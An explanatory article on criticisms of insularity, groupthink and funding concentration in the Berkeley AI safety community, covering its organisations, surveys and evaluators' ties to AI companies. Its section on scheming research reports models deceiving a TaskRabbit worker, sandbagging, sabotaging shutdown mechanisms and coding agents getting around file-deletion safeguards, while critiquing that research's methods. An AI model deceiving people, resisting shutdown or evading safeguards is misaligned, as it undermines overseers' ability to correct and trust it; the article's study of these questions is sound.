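# Critiques of insularity and groupthink in the Berkeley AI safety scene

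## How AI safety work gathered in Berkeley, and what critics object to

Berkeley, California, has one of the world's densest clusters of people working on AI safety, which is research and policy work intended to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Many of them share offices, houses and friends, and much of their funding comes from the same few donors. Critics, many of them insiders, think this arrangement harms the field's judgement, while defenders think it helps a small field work quickly.

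Two movements supplied many of the people. The rationalist community is a social and intellectual movement that grew around LessWrong, an online forum for writing about reasoning and AI risk. The blogger Venkatesh Rao, in *EA Safety* (2026), traces its beginnings to another blog, Overcoming Bias, around 2006. Its best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had already founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Many prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's essays, and a very long work of Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article from late 2025. (Transformer is a news site about AI. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is also the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.)

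Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to do the most good per unit of money or effort. At first they focused mostly on malaria nets, deworming and kidney donation, but some took up AI risk early, when few other donors would fund work on it.

The three groups overlap only partly. A rationalist may have no interest in charity, an effective altruist may work on farm animals, and many university AI safety researchers belong to neither movement. In Berkeley the overlap is unusually large. Transformer reports that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. This is a reporter's impression, not a survey finding, though few people in the scene would find it surprising.

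### How the hub formed

The two organisations that started the hub both came from outside the Bay Area. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, moved there in February 2005. According to *The SF Bay Area*, a community-written history on the Alignment Forum last updated in 2020, the institute announced that it wanted better contact with donors and hoped to find staff and collaborators. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Coefficient Giving later grew, finished moving from New York to San Francisco in February 2013. The EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours followed in 2016 and 2017, then left for the UK in 2019. MIRI later looked for a new location outside the Bay Area.

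Some local organisations encouraged the migration. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning, reported in 2017 that moving to the Bay Area because of CFAR was among the strongest predictors that a participant's "expected impact" had increased. This is weak evidence that moving helps, because CFAR was assessing its own work and people who move for a cause were probably more committed to begin with.

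The AI industry gave people another reason to come. Google, Meta, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley were already in the region when OpenAI started in San Francisco at the end of 2015, and Anthropic followed in 2021. A new safety organisation would have had good reason to choose the Bay Area even if MIRI had stayed away. Donors help explain why the hub began so early, but the companies probably better explain why it kept growing.

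The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley in 2016. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) dates four of the scene's main organisations to 2021: Redwood Research, which works on keeping untrusted AI systems under control; the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work; the training programme MATS; and the shared office Constellation. METR, which measures what AI models can do, began inside the Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023.

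MATS brings newcomers to Berkeley for twelve weeks of mentorship, funding and housing, and also has an office in London. In a call for applications, MATS said it had trained more than 450 researchers in three and a half years, and that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Transformer reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

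### Constellation and its neighbours

Constellation began as a side project of Redwood Research, which ran it as a shared office for organisations concerned with humanity's long-term future. An early Redwood hiring notice lists staff of MIRI, the Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) as frequent users. Constellation is now a separate nonprofit. Its April 2026 job advertisement, *Director of Business Operations* (2026), describes a 60,000-square-foot research centre in downtown Berkeley, about 30 employees, a wider network of 600 people, and a budget of roughly $20 million a year from Coefficient Giving.

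The number of people who use the building is less certain. In May 2025 Constellation said it was more than 100 a week. Its 2026 job advertisements give different figures. The one for a *Talent Mobilization Program Coordinator* gives over 200 a week, the one for a *Senior Business Operations Generalist* gives over 250 a week, and the April advertisement gives 250 working together each day. Because the 2026 figures come from recruiting copy and not attendance counts, they support only a rough estimate of a couple of hundred regulars, up sharply in a year. These people come from dozens of organisations, including nonprofits, universities, governments and the AI companies. METR has described itself as based in Constellation's offices.

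According to Constellation's *Programs*, the centre gives ongoing access to "established individuals and organizations in our network" whose work fits its mission and benefits from being nearby. Everyone else needs a place on a programme or an invitation for a short visit, which is open in principle to experienced people from other industries. The Astra Fellowship pairs newer researchers with senior advisers for three to six months, an incubator supports people starting organisations, and a three-month residency takes generalists. A visiting fellowship for people already working full-time on AI safety takes a new cohort every quarter. According to Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, fellows receive housing, travel and meals but no stipend, are expected in the office at least three days a week, and can stay for up to six months in any two years. Anyone can apply or email the staff to recommend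 a friend.

These programmes bring people to the Berkeley hub. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, says in a testimonial on Constellation's site that a long-term move to Berkeley and a job at Redwood probably would not have happened without the visiting fellowship, at least not within the following year. The centre's research staff also support fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI, so the same team helps bring people into both nonprofits and the companies those nonprofits scrutinise.

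Constellation is open to some outside people and views. Its interim chief executive, Nicole Ross, previously worked at Coefficient Giving, GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism, the sort of career critics have in mind. But its published staff list also includes a former civil rights litigator, who runs briefings for senior decision-makers from outside the field, and the founder of a conference for people who disagree about AI.

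The other well-known site is Lighthaven, a former hotel with a garden. The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) describes it as a gated complex of five buildings covering much of a city block, where rationalists meet technology figures and other like-minded people. Its owner, Lightcone Infrastructure, also runs LessWrong. Lightcone had earlier opened a shared office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk, which ran from August 2021 for about a year and a half. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, runs another shared office, FAR.Labs, which is free to visitors for up to four weeks and charges longer-term members. CHAI is at UC Berkeley.

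### How large the field is, and how much of it is in Berkeley

The most useful estimate of the field's size comes from McAleese, who used a web search and an AI research tool to list AI safety organisations, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time in the field worldwide in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was 400.

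Readers of the analysis found both undercounts and overcounts. A member of CHAI pointed out that the method counts people at organisations with an AI safety label, so it misses many Chinese groups, as well as academics who do the work without the label. CHAI's entry was 10, but the true figure was nearer 18. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, England, said the centre's entry of 25 was too high because perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks in question. McAleese accepted much of this. The 1,100 is best read as the number of people at organisations that call their work AI safety, give or take a few hundred.

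There is no sound published figure for the share of the AI safety field in Berkeley or the Bay Area, and McAleese's lists don't record location. The technical entries for the best-known Berkeley groups (METR, MATS, Constellation, FAR.AI, CHAI, Redwood, the Alignment Research Center and the university groups of Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song) add up to about 120 people, or a fifth of the technical total. This is a rough estimate. Some of those people work in London or from home, smaller Berkeley groups are missing, and adding the safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic across the bay would raise the regional figure considerably. Still, it casts doubt on any claim that most of the field is in one city. The UK government's AI Security Institute alone has 75 people on the two lists, more than any Berkeley organisation, and the European AI Office has 50.

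A broader definition makes the field look even more scattered. ETO's *AI safety*, from a data project at Georgetown University, counts English-language research articles from 2019 to 2024. Authors at American organisations contributed to 21% of them and authors at Chinese organisations to 12%. Most of those articles have little to do with the catastrophic risks that Berkeley researchers focus on, so the figures don't show what share of the work on those risks happens in Berkeley.

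A better count may come from a survey of every organisation's headcount and spending, which MATS paid for in the spring of 2026. The contractor who gathered the data published some notes, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), without the totals. One difficulty was avoiding double-counting, since the same people appeared in senior positions at different organisations, often because a funder had taken an advisory role in each. Before the survey, the contractor, a self-described "periphery insider", had never heard of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy group with 34 employees and a former congressman as founder.

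### Four charges that critics run together

Transformer writes that funders and researchers who "live and work in the same handful of buildings" in a few cities form a bubble in which people may mistake groupthink for truth. This criticism includes at least four accusations, which need different evidence.

Critics object to geographic concentration, meaning that too much of the work happens in one place. They also object to social closure, meaning that members have few friends, housemates or romantic partners outside the group. A third objection is that members depend for money and jobs on a few funders and on employers who hire people they know, so someone who falls out with them has few places to go. The charge of groupthink concerns how people think and what happens in meetings, and it is by far the hardest of the four to check.

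Geographic concentration is distinct from closure, dependence and groupthink. For example, a mathematician on a Canadian university's payroll might take a desk at Constellation for a year, spend weekends with old friends who teach school, and tell everyone at lunch that they are wrong about AI. That person would add only to the concentration in Berkeley. A researcher in Warsaw who has never visited California might talk only to people from LessWrong, live on a grant from Coefficient Giving, and keep quiet about a doubt because everyone else in the online group seems sure. That case involves closure, dependence and groupthink, and opening an office in Warsaw would not fix them.

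The psychologist Irving Janis developed the theory of groupthink in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) to explain how capable advisers had approved disasters such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that the wish for unanimity in a close-knit group can overpower the effort to weigh alternatives realistically. Members censor their own doubts, take silence for agreement, and press dissenters to conform. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the rest. Janis thought this most likely when a cohesive group is cut off from outsiders, has members with similar backgrounds and a leader who pushes a favoured option, and is under stress from a serious threat. These conditions help explain why critics apply the term to Berkeley.

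Later research has only partly supported Janis's theory of groupthink. Janis drew it from historical cases whose outcomes were already known, which makes it easy to find the symptoms wherever a decision went badly. Experiments have given it weaker support, especially the idea that closeness itself leads to bad decisions. In an early test, Matie Flowers (1977) gave teams of students a crisis to solve, with some teams made up of acquaintances and others of strangers. Teams whose leaders pushed their own view proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, but whether the members knew one another made no clear difference. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller reviewed the research in 1993 and found little support for the full model. Robert Baron argued in 2005 that the symptoms are real but occur in many kinds of ordinary groups, including ones without the conditions Janis thought necessary.

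Shared houses and friendships in Berkeley therefore do not establish groupthink. Evidence that people hold back doubts in front of senior figures would be much stronger. Agreement does not establish groupthink either, because researchers may agree after the evidence persuaded each of them separately. They may also have learned the subject from the same essays and picked up the same blind spots (an epistemic monoculture), or they may be adopting the opinions of people they respect without working through the reasons (deference). Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, says in another testimonial for Constellation that conversations there were "an essential part" of forming views on how AI could become dangerous and which research matters most. This shows that the conversations were influential, but not whether their influence was good.

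### Who has made these criticisms

The earliest complaints came from rationalists and were mostly about what happened to people who moved. In November 2017 the LessWrong user bendini described enthusiasts who "make the pilgrimage to Berkeley, go quiet on social media", and seem like different people six months later. Another account from that period, also excerpted in Alignment Forum's history, describes newcomers who arrived on a promise of community and found a tiny number of well-connected people whose time everyone wanted. Others disagreed, including the LessWrong writer mingyuan, who in February 2018 called moving to the Bay one of the best things a person could do about existential risk because it put them among hundreds of possible collaborators.

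By 2023 the argument had turned to research. In a LessWrong post, David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety, listed the reasons colleagues outside universities gave for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues. One was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

Journalists took up the subject in 2025. The New York Times article on Lighthaven, published that August, treated the rationalists as something close to a religion. Transformer's article on insularity followed towards the end of the year. In spring 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* added the political complaint that the field had traditionally excluded the public "by design".

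The most recent critics are more worried about power. Rao, who has friends throughout the scene, wrote in September 2026 that it had become too big and consequential to ignore safely. In November, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that EA had grown too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and called for humanists to take the lead instead.

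## The charge that a closed circle thinks alike, and the replies

AI safety researchers have built their own places to train, publish and argue, and critics think this leaves too few outsiders in a position to catch their mistakes. Transformer published the fullest version of this argument, which covers the whole field and treats London and the Bay Area as the field's two centres. Coefficient Giving supports the field and is also Transformer's main funder, so it is helping to pay for this criticism.

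### Research without outside referees

Much safety research first appears as a blog post or preprint, before peer review. Many researchers post on LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where new members need the trust of existing ones and working on AI alignment professionally isn't enough to get in. The people who judge a piece of work therefore often learned the subject the same way its author did. Transformer argues that ideas get too little scrutiny as a result, and that a few crowd out the rest.

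The article's main example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal parts to learn how it produces its outputs. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and so rediscover known methods. Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its interpretability work the week the article came out, which suggests that enthusiasm had exceeded the results, but also that a large employer could change course.

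Researchers who skip peer review have decent reasons. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Reviewing is also unpaid, and so many overworked academics have used ChatGPT to do it that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, condemned the practice. Readers who replied to Transformer said the critique was a few years out of date, that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference, and that academia might do no better in a fair comparison. They gave no figures, though the claim about MATS would be easy to check.

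Mainstream venues may also have blind spots. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes an argument from the introduction to a special issue of the journal First Monday that a small group of industrialists constrains what computer science publications can contain. If that is right, safety researchers who sent more papers to conferences would gain readers, but not necessarily independent ones.

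In the same issue, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, describe how people in AI safety form and spread their beliefs. They examine online forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They open with the example of a student who joins a reading group, takes up the cause, gets a job building language models, and spends the evenings reading the community's papers on making those models safer. By then, the same community has supplied the student's question, career and much of the evidence. This is a plausible account of how a mistake could spread, but it doesn't show that one has. Ahmed and colleagues also don't compare AI safety with other young fields, which recruit students and award prizes too.

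### Political sameness

A LessWrong post about the "Berkeley Bubble" makes a political version of the complaint. Classical liberals, who favour free markets and limited government, and conservatives who care about the rule of law already distrust any power that voters and courts can't remove. An advanced AI tied to the state and a few corporations would be such a power, so these people ought to be allies. But the post argues that safety people in Berkeley seldom meet them and may lose friends for treating them as peers, so hardly anyone learns to make the argument in terms that conservatives find natural.

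The writer's main example is an appearance by Eliezer Yudkowsky on EconTalk, an economics podcast with many classical liberal listeners. Yudkowsky gave the usual arguments about badly aimed optimising machines and, in the writer's view, missed the chance to warn against a new unaccountable "sovereign". The writer also criticises MIRI for putting comfort first in its search for a new location.

One podcast is weak evidence about a city, since Yudkowsky might well have said the same things after ten years in Boston. The claim about lost friends would matter more if anyone had documented it. Still, the argument points to a problem that peer review wouldn't fix. People who know only one political tribe could fail to persuade the others even if every technical belief in Berkeley were correct.

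### Doubts that people keep to themselves

McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for FAR.AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024, and asked whether the community had made any big mistakes. Eight said it was too insular, and four said it had too little independent thought. These counts are minimums, because the interviews didn't all cover the same topics and someone who never mentioned insularity may still have thought it a problem. The question also invited complaints, and the group was small and drawn from the whole field, so the counts can't show how common the opinion is in Berkeley.

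The eight also had different concerns. Some wanted more contact with universities or social scientists, some wanted better relations with researchers on AI ethics, and some disliked the jargon. One interviewee partly defended the jargon because shorthand saves people from explaining the same concept repeatedly. Shared assumptions save time too, since a team that kept reopening the question of whether AI could be dangerous would finish very little. The four who worried about independent thought were more troubled by deference to a few figures such as Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. One of the four, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer without realising it, in which case asking them whether they defer won't reveal much.

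Some evidence counts against the charge. McLean met more opposition to the standard views than expected, and concluded that the field is more divided than outsiders may think. The LessWrong user aog, in *aog's shortform*, describes two influential camps. One, around MIRI, LessWrong and the campaign group Pause AI, thinks catastrophe is likely and wants to pause or stop AI development. The other, around Constellation, Redwood, METR and Anthropic, works with the companies on practical safety techniques. Both camps have a strong presence in Berkeley, which is evidence against a single shared view there.

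People who quarrel about nearly everything else can still share a premise that none of them examines. Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks the field assumes that any sufficiently capable AI will resemble an animal-like being, an anthropomorphism that in Drexler's view "approaches dogma".

The most direct evidence about Berkeley itself comes from a visitor who asked people there in February 2023 which opinions they had trouble voicing. The visitor conducted fewer than ten formal interviews and spoke more informally with about 30 people, then wrote up the experiences of around ten of them as vignettes under Shakespearean names. Some experiences seemed typical and others surprising, so the vignettes can't show how common any of them is. Months later, each person reported whether they still stood by their account.

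- "Brabantio", a young alignment researcher, kept quiet about AI policy because any opinion felt like declaring loyalty to a whole cluster of others. He later withdrew his endorsement of this account.
- "Taurus" had doubts about Anthropic taking cloud computing from Google but hid them from friends who worked there, partly for fear that they would wonder whether he was on their team. He later weakened his endorsement where friends were concerned and kept it for more distant acquaintances.
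- "Othello" suspected that a friend's work at an AI company might turn out anywhere between insignificant and civilisation-ending. He didn't press the matter because it would have been unbearably awkward. His endorsement later grew stronger.

People withdrew their endorsement of three of the 23 vignettes and weakened it for six. Within months, they had withdrawn or weakened their endorsement of five of the six vignettes about self-censorship at work, compared with one of the five about self-censorship in social life. The vignettes are consistent with two explanations. Newcomers may have been nervous at first and then found that they could speak freely, or they may have absorbed the local norms and stopped noticing them.

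Defenders reply that the scene argues in public all the time. Even Transformer praises LessWrong and the Alignment Forum for detailed, good-faith discussions that traditional venues rarely match. But public argument can catch only the errors and doubts that people are willing to post. "Seyton", another interviewee, avoided criticising other people's alignment research because the fights were tedious and critics usually had to sign their names. "Cato" kept half-formed ideas private because people would tear them down.

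### The dispute over AI "scheming"

One way to check whether shared expectations have damaged work in the field is to look at research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers or users don't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They work at the UK AI Security Institute in London, so their criticism comes from outside Berkeley but inside the field.

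The ape research began well, when a chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers collected such examples without asking how often they would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimp, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly cueing the signs. After he published his findings, funders withdrew.

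Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in scheming research: reliance on anecdotes, missing controls, vague theory, and language that implies intentions. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire and deceive a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get past a test that screens out bots. Retellings often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In a study of "sandbagging", or hiding one's abilities, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics. The models did so, and the researchers warned governments about sandbagging, but the experiment couldn't rule out that the models were just following instructions.

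Summerfield and colleagues also note that "a small set of overlapping authors" from a tight-knit community wrote most of these papers. They see an ever-present risk of groupthink but don't test for it. Hurried work in a new field often lacks controls even without social pressure.

A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers replied on LessWrong, welcoming the critique and accepting much of it. The researcher argued that an experiment needs a control condition if it estimates how often a model misbehaves unprompted, but that a single failure, even in a contrived setting, is enough to refute the claim that a model always follows its rules. The researcher also defended talk of beliefs and goals, arguing that such talk accurately describes a character who has them when a model plays one, and that users mostly meet the default assistant character. Summerfield and colleagues had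 already conceded that waiting for every control has a downside, because AI abilities grow quickly while a chimp's do not.

Later work partly supports each side. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ETH Zurich, discusses an experiment in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when told to allow the shutdown. The experimenters linked this to self-preservation. The safety researchers Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda re-examined the behaviour and traced much of it to ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish their task. Gupta and colleagues also rescored one set of model answers with different automated judges and scoring rules, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They ask for stronger evidence but don't dismiss the underlying findings.

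*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports 698 scheming-related incidents outside the laboratory between October 2025 and March 2026, found by searching more than 183,000 transcripts that people had shared on X. They include coding agents that got around safeguards against deleting files, but none was catastrophic. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. The incidents show that some of this behaviour occurs without researchers setting it up. They can't show how often models misbehave, because the count depends on what users chose to post and includes behaviour only related to scheming, such as disobedience without concealment.

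The worry has held up better than some of the experiments behind it. Several researchers read ambiguous results as stronger support for their community's expectations than they were, as would happen if the groupthink charge were true. But other safety researchers caught some of the errors fairly quickly, which members of a closed circle wouldn't have done.

### What 59 opinions are worth

Shared error matters because it removes most of the benefit of asking many people. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and any two people's errors have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is then one person's variance multiplied by (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *m* fully independent judges, it would be one person's variance divided by *m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the group is worth:

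*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A group of 59 people is equivalent to about 9 independent judges if *r* = 0.1 and about 2 if *r* = 0.5. Both values of *r* are hypothetical, since nobody knows the real one for AI safety. Adding people helps little, because a group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/*r* independent judges, which is ten when *r* is 0.1.

In February 2026, a survey of people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in AI safety and related fields, covered the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The organisers published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The full range was 5% to 95%, and people at those extremes plainly don't share a party line. Respondents agreed more closely on timing.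 Half of them chose a year between 2031 and 2036 as the date by which AI that could automate over 90% of jobs is as likely as not to exist.

This spread doesn't measure shared error. If the same bad argument had led everyone at the summit to add 15 points to their estimate, the answers would be just as scattered. The standard deviation was 24 points. If the answers are noisy estimates of one correct figure, their mean would typically be off by about 3 points with independent errors, about 9 with a correlation of 0.1 between errors, and about 24 with a correlation of 0.5.

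The survey also started an argument about insularity on the forum where it appeared. One commenter called it an echo chamber because the organisers had invited people partly for their beliefs, recommended memos by central figures, and then polled the attendees. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. Another commenter listed five clusters of thinkers outside the summit's main outlook, including MIRI, Pause AI and academic machine learning. An attendee thought that about half of these clusters were decently represented.

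Surveys of AI researchers at large allow only a rough comparison. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey with 4,260 usable responses, in which only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. That figure isn't comparable to the summit's median of 25%, because a person may think extinction fairly likely and still worry more about misuse next year. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers is more comparable because it asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this question treats researchers as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. It also covers only AI, while the summit's question covered every cause. A large gap probably remains, and selection explains at least part of it, because people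 who put the risk at 1% seldom build a career around it.

### Telling evidence from pressure

People in Berkeley might agree because they have seen the same evidence, defer to others, or feel uncomfortable dissenting. The people who moved there may also have been the ones who already agreed. Asking researchers the same questions once under their names and once anonymously could help distinguish these explanations. Those who were uncomfortable dissenting would answer differently when anonymous, while those persuaded by the evidence would give the same answers both times.

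If people in the Berkeley scene agree because it selects like-minded people, newcomers would already have shared its views before they arrived. MATS and Constellation's visiting fellowship take people in cohorts, so their staff could record applicants' estimates and reasons, ask again after a year, and put the same questions to applicants who narrowly missed a place. Agreement from the start would mean that Berkeley hadn't converted the successful applicants, whereas a move towards their hosts' views that the near-misses didn't make would mean that something in Berkeley had changed their minds.

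To find out whether newcomers agreed because of the arguments or out of deference, the staff could show some of them a senior researcher's estimate without the reasons, and show others the reasons without the name or the estimate. An outsider would have to run the anonymous rounds, because in a scene this small a distinctive argument can identify the person who makes it.

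## The charge that money and jobs depend on a few people, and the replies

People may keep a doubt private because raising it is awkward, or because they fear losing a grant or a job. Critics think people in AI safety have reason for that fear, because one funder supplies most of the money and employers prefer people they already know. Most of the evidence on money and hiring covers the whole field. The part specific to Berkeley mainly concerns METR and Redwood, two local organisations that AI companies have let in to check their safety work.

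### How much of the money comes from one funder

A 2026 guide for people seeking AI safety grants gives estimates of what each large funder gave in 2025 and would give in 2026. Adding up its entries produces these totals, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026 (expected) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 72% | 1,000 | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 350 | 20% |
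| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 14% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 30 | 2% |
| All others | 29 | 5% | 50 | 3% |
| Total | 554 | | 1,780 | |

Coefficient Giving's share falls even though its giving more than doubles, because other funders' giving is growing faster. Economists sometimes convert shares into an equivalent number of equal-sized firms by squaring each share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the sum. By that measure, AI safety had the equivalent of 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 and has 2.6 in 2026.

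These figures are rough. Some are guesses, and the 2026 estimate for Longview simply doubles its giving in the first half of the year. The guide counts some money twice, when one funder gives to another that then makes its own grants, and it leaves out what AI companies spend on safety themselves. Separate funders can also share donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both also support Lightcone Commons, a new fund among the "others".

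The $1 billion figure for Coefficient Giving may be too high. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected it to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all causes, with about half going to global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026). The other half would have to cover AI, farm animals and several other causes. If $700 million of that went to AI safety, Coefficient Giving's share would be 47%.

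Even an exact share wouldn't show how exposed any one organisation is. Redwood reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box. It kept working and spent $2.9 million in 2024. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded it $36.6 million, more than twelve times its 2024 spending. Accounting may explain part of the swing in revenue, since American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in the year a donor promises it. But an organisation with finances like these has an obvious reason to care what its main donor thinks.

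The founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety organisation, made the complaint more bluntly after Coefficient Giving turned down a request for $1 million, saying the field has "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". A rejected applicant isn't neutral, but the description fits the 2025 figures fairly well.

### Would two big funders be better than one?

In July 2026, an adviser to wealthy donors argued that two organizations like Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as big. The adviser considers funding too concentrated if nobody else could become a grantee's main supporter after the current one left, and thought this was true for many of Coefficient Giving's grantees.

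The adviser had sat in strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. If that is common, the funder influences work that nobody has asked it to judge. The field also neglects whatever the funder overlooks, because no one else can pay for it. A scandal at the funder or a loss of its assets could hurt most organisations at once. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 did a lot of damage, even though its foundation had supplied a fairly small part of the movement's money.

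The adviser also listed objections. New funders would have less experience, might poach grantmakers from existing ones, and could accidentally pay for the same project twice. They might also hire people with the same views as existing funders, and so add no new perspective. This seems a real risk, since *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, reports that only a few dozen people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers. The adviser replied that plenty of capable people work outside effective altruism, including many of the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who had recently lost their jobs.

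The adviser worried most about harmful projects. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project can get funded if just one of them misjudges it. Suppose each funder independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly backing a particular harmful project. The chance that at least one of *k* funders backs it is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 5% for one funder, about 10% for two, and about 54% for fifteen. Fifteen is roughly the largest number of major funders the adviser thought new money could support.

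By the same arithmetic, a second funder also helps good projects. If each funder wrongly rejects a particular good project 40% of the time, two funders will both reject it only 16% of the time. Both rates are invented, and correlated errors would weaken both effects. A second large funder is a good idea if the main problem is good work going unfunded, but a worse one if a single bad grant could do enormous harm. As a compromise, the adviser suggested a handful of professional funders who compare notes. That seems sensible, provided they still make their own judgments.

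The adviser has a stake in this and disclosed it. The adviser's firm makes its money by advising donors, and the adviser also runs a fund, though in global health.

### Ties between evaluators and AI companies

Money also links funders to the companies whose work their grantees examine. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that evaluate AI systems or support such work. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities, which then set up evaluators, and staff who move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell.

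Holden Karnofsky, a prominent example, co-founded Coefficient Giving and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* treats the marriage as part of a conflict of interest. The newsletter found no evidence that his job at Anthropic had influenced any grant, but it also found no mechanism to prevent such influence.

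The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough to oversee Anthropic. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which would otherwise be expensive. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the think tank RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares Constellation's offices with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to step aside. METR has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access.

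METR has tried to reduce its dependence on the usual donors, and its supporters now include the Pew Charitable Trusts. This protects it from a funder's displeasure, but it still depends on companies to grant it access voluntarily.

Some of the gaps in the evaluators' own rules look easy to close. The forum's standard includes a question about whether evaluation staff currently work for the company or its direct competitors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that this misses people who have just left the company or hope to join it. One evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there and could still correctly answer "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so the problem is the question, not concealment. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

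### METR's reviews as a test

Several of METR's reviews of the companies were critical, which counts against the claim that these ties made it lenient. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this.

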